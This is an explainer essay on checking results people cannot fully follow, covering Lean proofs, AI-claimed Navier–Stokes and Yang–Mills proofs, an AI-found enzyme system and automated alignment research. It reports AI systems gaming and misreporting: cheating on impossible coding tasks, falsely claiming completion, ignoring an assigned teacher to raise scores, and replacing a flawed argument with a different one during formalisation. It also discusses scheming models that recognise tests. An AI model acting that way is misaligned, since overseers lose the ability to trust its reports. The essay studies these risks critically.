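In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They argued by hand that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that a smallest counterexample couldn't contain any of them.

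Nobody could repeat by hand the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, because a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it works. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that they accept some of his results just because "Simon says" so, although his proofs are too long for anyone else to check. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, even if people had better evidence that the computer was reliable. Paul Teller replied that surveying is only how people find out whether they have a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to do so.

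Checking a proof by hand isn't very reliable either. A student who went through about 40 percent of one of the hand-checked parts of Appel and Haken's proof found a significant error, which the two mathematicians repaired.

Human referees struggled even more with the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales announced in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. A leading journal appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The barrier was time, since they understood the methods but ran out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

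By then, Hales had begun a project to have a computer check every step, which his team finished in 2014. The team worked from a new version of the proof, which Hales had written for the project and which divided up space differently. The project therefore confirmed the theorem, but not the text that the referees had read.

### What people have to trust in Lean

Hales's project was an example of formal verification. Many mathematicians now do this in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. A bug in the parts of Lean that help to find the steps shouldn't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The kernel could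 also have a bug, but programmers have written independent versions of it, and anyone can run a proof through several of them.

Suppose the theorem is that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. A person might prove it by noting that *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) and that one of two consecutive numbers is even. An AI system might write 10,000 lines of pointless algebra that reach the same conclusion. The kernel would accept both proofs, and a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the one-line statement of the theorem.

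The reader should also check that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", or add a new axiom, which could be the theorem itself. A built-in command lists everything that a theorem assumes, so the reader can easily rule out both.

Reading the statement can be much harder, because it depends on definitions that may not mean what they seem to. With the natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, because the natural numbers don't include negative numbers. A worse problem occurs when a theorem's conditions contradict each other. A theorem about every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever it claims, because there are no such numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to make sure that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

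When people translate a proof into Lean themselves, they usually come to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) describes how about a dozen mathematicians formalised a difficult argument by Peter Scholze. Each took the parts that suited their expertise, and Scholze answered their questions online. AI systems can now do the translation, so a theorem may have a formal proof before anyone has understood either version.

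### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out. Its core shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

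The company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, some aiming for a proof and others for a disproof. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on Navier–Stokes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take one person more than 700 years. Nobody needs to read them all, because people can check a proof without knowing how the agents found it.

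The proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, mainly because the Lean code had compiled as expected, but that mathematicians had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

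His comment suggests that the barrier was mostly time and bad writing. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building singularities (points where the speed becomes infinite) by combining an endless series of smooth solutions. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize, and the AI proof seems to have overcome that obstacle. Specialists already knew the general strategy, so the proof isn't yet an example of ideas that people can't grasp.

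The official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. Statement A is that a fluid in unbounded space stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's system proved statement C, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid and the motion breaks down. A and C don't contradict each other, so the result leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, though someone who read only that fluids can "blow up" might think the system had shown this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. The people who set the goal had deliberately allowed this kind of solution, so the system didn't exploit a loophole, but a reader has to know what statement C permits to see that.

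### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example with the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. In one test, a bad proof of this theorem used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(*x*) is 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean code that compiles, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof based on that instead. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the written proof was sound.

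This happens because AI systems translate a proof by writing Lean code, running the checker, and revising the code until the checker accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code preserves the original reasoning, and if the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument. The result scores perfectly by the stated measure, but it doesn't establish whether the written proof works.

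Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation for an unknown function *φ* of two variables that repeat periodically:

(√2 − 1) ∂*φ*/∂*y*₁ + ∂*φ*/∂*y*₂ = *F*.

The proof needs to bound the first *m* derivatives of *φ* using derivatives of *F*. The usual method is to write both functions as sums of waves, each with a frequency *k* made up of two whole numbers. Solving the equation can make a wave larger by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by about (1 + |*k*|)^*m*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Apart from constants, each wave then contributes at most

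(1 + |*k*|)^*m* × (1 + |*k*|) × (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4) = (1 + |*k*|)^−3.

In two dimensions, the total of these contributions is finite whenever the power is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean version assumes five, which makes the last power −4. The total is still finite, but the result is weaker because it needs a stronger assumption about *F*.

This difference looks harmless. *F* is smooth in this problem, so it has derivatives of every order, and the whole Lean proof compiles without the four-derivative bound.

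A deeper difference between the written proof and the Lean code is in how they bound the effect of pressure. To show that the fluid has no smooth solution, a proof must rule out another, better-behaved solution that starts in the same way. The written proof takes two solutions and shows that their velocities are identical. One step bounds the effect of pressure in terms of the size of the difference between the velocities. The Lean code uses a substantively different argument to prove another bound, which also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper has an inequality that relates these two quantities, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that it can't be used to turn the Lean bound into the written one, and they find the two bounds hard to compare.

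They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The mismatch therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to apply a lemma from the paper to another equation, because Lean may have checked only a weaker version of that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues recommend giving such papers the same peer review as any others.

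They also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, since resolving ambiguities in ordinary language can be harder than deciding whether a program halts. This worst-case result rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code. The comparison is slow, though GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these two differences in about three minutes when the researchers asked it to look at the relevant passage.

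### Yang–Mills

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiment. The problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it has a rigorous and consistent mathematical definition, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

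The written proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to lead an outside committee that would examine it. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee kept the proof private at first because its members wanted to be convinced it was correct, and many mathematicians criticised the secrecy.

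On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. Mint reports that the physicists had checked whether the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. After further criticism they released the written proof too, and defended their decision to examine such an important claim before distributing it.

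In principle, this division of work is sensible. The kernel can check a million lines for logical errors far more reliably than five physicists could, and the physicists can much better judge whether the formal statement is about Yang–Mills theory. But their statement was harder to read than the one given to the reviewers of the Navier–Stokes proof, because mathematicians don't fully agree on how to define a quantum field theory.

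Earlier in the year, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had used Lean to construct the simplest kind of quantum field theory, a "free" one in which particles never interact, and to prove that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. A critique, *Formalization of QFT?*, argues that nearly all the work went into fitting the theory into a framework that suits only a narrow class of fields.

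The free theory also shows how a formal statement about Yang–Mills could go wrong. If the statement only required that some theory satisfy those axioms, the free theory would satisfy it, and a million-line Lean proof could have nothing to do with the forces inside an atom. The statement also has to connect the theory to the Yang–Mills equations, and reviewers have to judge whether the connection is strong enough.

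Critics objected that the theorem OpenAI proved is not the one the prize requires. A standard way to construct the theory is to replace continuous space with a grid of points in a finite box, where everything is well defined, and then make the grid finer and the box larger. The difficulty is to show that the results approach a single limit. A weaker kind of argument, called compactness, shows only that some subsequence of the approximations approaches a limit, and different subsequences can approach different limits. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so compactness guarantees that some subsequence converges, but one converges to 0 and another to 1.

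The official description of the problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs that rely only on compactness, unless they also establish important properties of the limit, such as the axioms and the mass gap. The critics say that OpenAI's proof relies only on compactness and establishes no comparable properties. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper acknowledges that it proves neither a mass gap nor that the limit for an infinitely large box is unique.

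Mint reports that the committee thinks the proof satisfies the existence part. Its judgement carries some weight, because Jaffe helped write the exclusion and sat on the committee. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". The wording of the problem supports the critics unless the proof establishes enough else about the limit. Running the kernel again wouldn't help, because both sides could accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about this.

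The proof builds on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle to completing the programme, but it was very complicated. He believes ten people like Bałaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people faced a time barrier here as well. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because decades passed without that many such people working on it.

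### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

Most AI proofs won't attract the attention of leading experts, as the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs did. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the typical result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro.

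About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 215 results had no formalisation. OpenAI warned that these might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

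Quick corrections are a good sign, but the number of problems attempted is a reason to be careful with the unformalised results. As an invented example, suppose a model can solve 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If reviewers approve 98 percent of the good proofs and 2 percent of the bad ones, they would publish 294 sound proofs and 74 flawed ones, so about one published proof in five would be wrong. That share would be much lower if the model often reported that it had failed instead of writing a wrong proof. With Lean, the share of logically flawed proofs that get through should be close to zero however many problems the model attempts.

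A formal proof can also leave people with much less to check. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs of all the results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that checking the translation means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But experts who did read the pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The formal statements don't show where a proof's ideas came from, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is correct.

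### What the reviewer still has to judge

Formal verification removes most of the difficulty that Hales's referees faced. If the kernel accepts a proof and the theorem is stated correctly, the theorem is true, whether the proof is 166 confusing pages or a million lines of code. Someone who has never studied fluids could run the check. This is a strong answer to the claim that people can't safely rely on work they don't understand, at least for work whose only purpose is to prove an exact statement.

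How much the reviewer still has to judge depends on the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude has also proved in Lean, is that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand that and, after a short lesson, compare it with the formal version. A reviewer of the Navier–Stokes statement has to understand what counts as a smooth force and a finite-energy solution. Reviewers need years of training to read the Yang–Mills statement, and specialists with that training disagree about whether it is the right one.

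A system that searches for anything the kernel will accept does not rule out a badly written statement, which may be the easiest one to prove. If the same system also translates the statement into Lean, a reviewer who checks only that the code compiles will miss the error. People can guard against this by writing or approving the formal statement before the search begins. They can also test the statement by proving simple consequences that should follow from it, or by confirming that an example that should fail does fail.

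People noticed the problems in these cases. Hansen's team published its comparison within a month of the Navier–Stokes announcement, and critics raised the exclusion in the Yang–Mills problem soon after the committee released the code. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary scrutiny. But both problems were famous, and critics could compare the results with official descriptions that experts had written more than 20 years earlier. Few of the 372 families published in October are likely to have a comparable description.

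## How are research results judged when no proof can be checked?

Scientists have to judge from evidence whether a drug lowers fever or an AI model is honest, because no proof-checking program like Lean can confirm such claims. They have often accepted a claim long before anyone understood why it was true.

### Checking a claim without understanding it

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Doctors could still test it by prediction. If aspirin lowers fever, patients who take it should cool down faster than similar patients who don't. The less likely that result would be if the drug did nothing, the more convincing it is.

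Other researchers can then repeat the trial, which is called replication. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of seeming to work in one trial. It has only a 0.25 percent chance of seeming to work in two separate trials, though if both use the same faulty thermometer, the second adds little evidence. Replications often fail to confirm the original result. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported the results of repeating 100 experiments published in refereed journals. Of the original studies, 97 percent had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 percent of the repeats did.

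More evidence comes from people who use a result in their own work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives the example of Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. It copies DNA at high temperatures and became the basis of PCR, a copying method used in much of modern diagnostics. A laboratory running PCR would soon find out if Taq didn't survive heat, even though it isn't trying to test this.

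These checks can miss harm that nobody is looking for, as they did with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Parents had given aspirin to children with flu for decades when, around 1980, researchers linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the liver and brain. The researchers compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who had been ill but didn't develop it.

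### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a finding that nobody yet understands. The company's biologists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote readable reports on 20.

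One report described an odd reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a gene for an unknown protein and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

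Anyone with the DNA sequence can easily check part of this by counting the repeats. Anthropic's human scientists then found in laboratory experiments that the repeats give rise to distinct short RNA molecules during a viral infection. This shows that the repeats are active, but not what they do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards. Nobody has shown that ART edits anything. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Finding out what the repeats do could take a while, as the history of CRISPR suggests. Biologists described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist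 viruses until 2007.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays the New York Times, he first found these enzymes in 2022. More than a year before Anthropic's announcement, his group identified the associated RNA molecules by analysing the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude and worried that Anthropic had used them in training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

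Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he can't demonstrate that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search depended on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his research.

The dispute over who deserves credit also affects how much evidence there is for the finding. If Mestre and Claude reached the same conclusion independently, their agreement makes it more believable, but the agreement would add almost nothing if Claude had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts. To find out, someone would have to compare Mestre's unpublished files with Anthropic's training data and the agents' records, because more laboratory work can't settle the question.

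The case is fairly reassuring for an overseer because biologists could test the claim without following the agents' search. But they had reports on only 20 of the 3,500 systems, and those reports would not have shown whether the agents had passed over a more important one.

### Agents with an unpublished research question

ART was a concrete object that people could take into a laboratory. Much research ends instead in a judgement about what a set of experiments means, which is harder to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents could search the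 web, but couldn't find the answers there. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

They rejected both papers. One, on the personas that language models adopt, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model that works with tables of data receives unfamiliar data, scored 1.

In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. That agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both graders also complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

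The agents' failures here were mostly failures of judgement. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and came up with hypotheses close to the graders' own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The papers that Lee, Kim and colleagues examined, by contrast, contained many false claims.

The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later did. For example, it noted that six failed statistics didn't show there was nothing to find. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is only weak evidence that an AI reviewer could supply a useful training signal, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally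 well on two bad papers.

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, both worked on the study, and its result fits their view that people notice bad work. But the graders had the unusual advantages of having spent months on the exact question and being able to devote days to a single paper. They also knew that an AI had written it and may have preferred their own approach. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. However, the study included no paper that looked good but was wrong, so it provides little evidence of how often such experts would miss one.

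Ordinary referees are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted.

Most tests of AI research avoid this problem by giving the agent a score to improve. Others can repeat the measurement to check whether the score rose, but not whether it still measures what people wanted it to measure. Anthropic found this when copies of Claude improved their score by ignoring the weak teacher they were supposed to use. Even without such tricks, a model that gives fewer dishonest answers on a test may have become more honest or may have learned to recognise the test.

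### Why errors in alignment research may go unnoticed

That ambiguity is central to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). They consider a popular plan for making very powerful AI safe, in which researchers use today's AI agents to study how to align the next generation, then use that generation to study the one after it, handing over more of the work each time. At every step, someone has to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

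They place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on which answers are right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, almost everyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few people could define exactly what a bus looks like. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

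Researchers have to judge what an experiment implies about a model's safety without a proof to check. They can't release a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves, so they study proxies, which are measurable things that they hope will track safety. They might give the model honesty tests, examine its internal activity, or train a smaller model to misbehave and study that. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. Combining many results into a single estimate also takes judgment, because the results may share a mistake.

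Human researchers make these errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot than errors like that one:

- Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss.
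- AI systems may make mistakes that no human would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under study that it is being tested.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to share errors.
- Agents can produce far more research, which leaves reviewers less time for each result and more connections between results to keep track of.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

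The evidence for these reasons is uneven. There is good evidence that volume strains reviewers, at least in software, where one company's engineers tripled their changes and left a growing share without human review. How training selects for unseen flaws is a large, separate question. Strange mistakes could be easier to notice than familiar ones, and the file name is obvious once someone looks for it. The last reason is still a prediction. Nguyen and Africa struggled to read the agents' papers because they were badly written, but could see what was wrong with the reasoning.

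Bowkis and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, cite developers' findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks 29 percent of the time. These figures show that models often produce misleading work when they can't succeed. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the cheating easy to identify, so the figures don't show how much misleading work gets past a reviewer who doesn't know.

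Science has made progress despite poor individual judgement because later experiments expose earlier errors, though this works better in physics than in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous system. A sceptic could answer that weaker systems provide many safer chances to learn from mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions or act in plainly deceptive ways. But they doubt that methods developed on such models will keep working on systems more capable than people. Tests on current models can neither fully answer that doubt nor show that the methods will fail.

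They also propose ways to test parts of the argument. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find the errors with AI help. The share they missed would give a miss rate for research, as planted flaws have done for code review.

### Ten studies with one assumption

An invented example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and several studies test it. A safe model always passes. All the studies assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and there is a 10 percent chance that this is wrong. If the assumption holds, an unsafe model has a one in three chance of passing each study, independently of the others. If the assumption is wrong, an unsafe model passes them all. Its chance of passing any single study is therefore

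0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

Someone who knows that figure but treats the studies as independent will calculate an unsafe model's chance of passing all *n* of them as 0.4ⁿ. The correct chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ. If an unsafe model passes every study with probability *L*, then a model that has passed them all is unsafe with probability *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Studies passed | Probability of being unsafe, if the studies are treated as independent | Correct probability |
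|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

After ten studies, the first method gives a risk of about 1 in 9,500, but the true risk is 1 in 11, or about 9.1 percent. The assessor judged the reliability of each study correctly and made a mistake only in combining them. Another 90 studies of the same kind would leave the risk about the same. Passing a single extra study that doesn't depend on the assumption would cut it to 3.8 percent, even if an unsafe model had a 40 percent chance of passing that study too.

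One practical response is to look for evidence that would fail for different reasons. AI agents might help, because they make it easy to study one question with many methods. But a real assessor doesn't know how likely a shared assumption is to be wrong, and may not have noticed that the studies share it. Bowkis and colleagues add that the reviewers may share blind spots with one another.

### Testing whether researchers understand their own results

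Researchers can't look for shared assumptions in work they haven't understood. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It argues that AI will probably produce more work than humans have time to oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand.

It proposes examining the people behind the research. Independent auditors working inside an AI company would choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. At short notice, they would question whoever directed the work and accepted its results, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defence. The researchers could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. They would need to understand the design, the process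 and the software's behaviour thoroughly, and to know the findings well. No single person would have to know everything, as long as each important aspect was understood by someone in the room. Auditors would look for evidence that the team already had this understanding when it approved the work, so that nobody could pass by cramming.

If a team failed an audit, the company would have to pause the release, even for internal use, of any system that depended on the work until the auditors confirmed that the team had fixed the problem. After repeated or critical failures, the unit would temporarily lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams could appeal, and managers couldn't punish individuals for failing.

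Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding without examining every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits could easily miss a single dangerous project, however.

The proposal has no track record, and its grading rules are still rough. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and competition could push companies to weaken the standard. Strict audits would also force a team to hold back a correct but very strange result if the team couldn't explain it.

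Passing an audit wouldn't show that the research is right. The engineers who introduced chlorine-based refrigerants could have explained their design, tests and results to any auditor of the time, and the refrigerants still damaged the ozone layer. The proposal also exempts researchers from explaining why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands. That exemption is reasonable, because nobody could pass without it, but whether a model is scheming depends largely on why it behaves as it does.

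## Can anyone judge an economic strategy or a chain of thousands of actions?

A company that buys its main supplier, or a government that rewrites its tax system, sees only what happened after that choice. It can't repeat the decision the way researchers can usually repeat an experiment. If an AI system recommended the choice, its overseers have to judge the advice from that one outcome.

### Why results are weak evidence about a strategy

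Suppose an AI system advises a manufacturer to buy its main supplier, and profits rise by 10 percent over the next three years. They might have risen by 20 percent without the purchase. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a reviewer has to compare the manufacturer with similar firms that didn't buy a supplier, and those firms will differ in other ways. The rise could also be luck, if demand grew for unrelated reasons. And the purchase may have left a rival unable to get parts, but the rival's losses don't appear in the manufacturer's accounts.

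Investment should be one of the easier strategies to judge by an outcome test, because an investor gets a return every year and can compare it with the market's. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year. This excess return varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, so in about one year in three it is more than 15 points away from its average. After *n* years, the observed average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 15/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, a result is convincing if it is at least two standard errors from zero. The investor therefore needs

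2 = 2 × 15/√*n*, which gives √*n* = 15 and *n* = 225 years.

Even after 225 years, the strategy would have only a 50 percent chance of passing, because its observed average would fall below 2 points half the time. It would need about 450 years to have an 80 percent chance. After ten years, a strategy this good would trail the market about a third of the time, and a worthless one would beat it half the time. Splitting the ten years into 120 months doesn't help, because the average monthly gain is a twelfth of the yearly one but the monthly standard deviation is more than a quarter of the yearly one.

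A steady record can also mislead. A strategy that gains 2 percent in 29 years out of 30 and loses 80 percent in the remaining one has a negative average return. But it has a 71 percent chance of going ten years without the loss, and until the loss comes, it looks better than the good strategy because it never has a bad year.

### When an answer can come sooner

A controlled trial creates the missing comparison case. Suppose a retail chain tries a new pricing strategy in a randomly chosen half of its shops, and sales growth has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across shops. With 450 shops in each group, a gain of 2 points after one year would be two standard errors from zero. This works only if the shops don't affect one another. If the new prices draw customers from the chain's other shops, the trial will exaggerate the benefit. A central bank can't run such a trial because it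 can't set a different interest rate for half the country's citizens.

Simulation is faster still, because a computer can simulate thousands of years in an afternoon. It could expose the strategy with the rare 80 percent loss, but only if the person who built the model included the event that causes the loss. An AI system that searches for the highest-scoring strategy in a simulation may also find one that depends on a mistake in the model.

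The third possibility is to look at many small decisions of the same kind. Under banking rules that took effect in 2007, large German banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors had to approve each model, and many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the estimates with actual default rates and found that the approved models significantly understated the risk. Had the banks used the actual rates, they would have needed 76 percent more capital for these loans.

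A single default is almost no evidence about a model, but a large collection of loans revealed the bias within a few years. The researchers also had a good comparison, because some firms had loans from two banks in the same year and only one of the banks had moved its loan to the new system. For the same firm, estimates that affected a bank's capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than estimates that didn't. Yet banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks exploited their discretion, though they acknowledge others. If the banks had failed, much of the cost could have fallen on deposit insurers and taxpayers.

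### How investors and boards judge specialists

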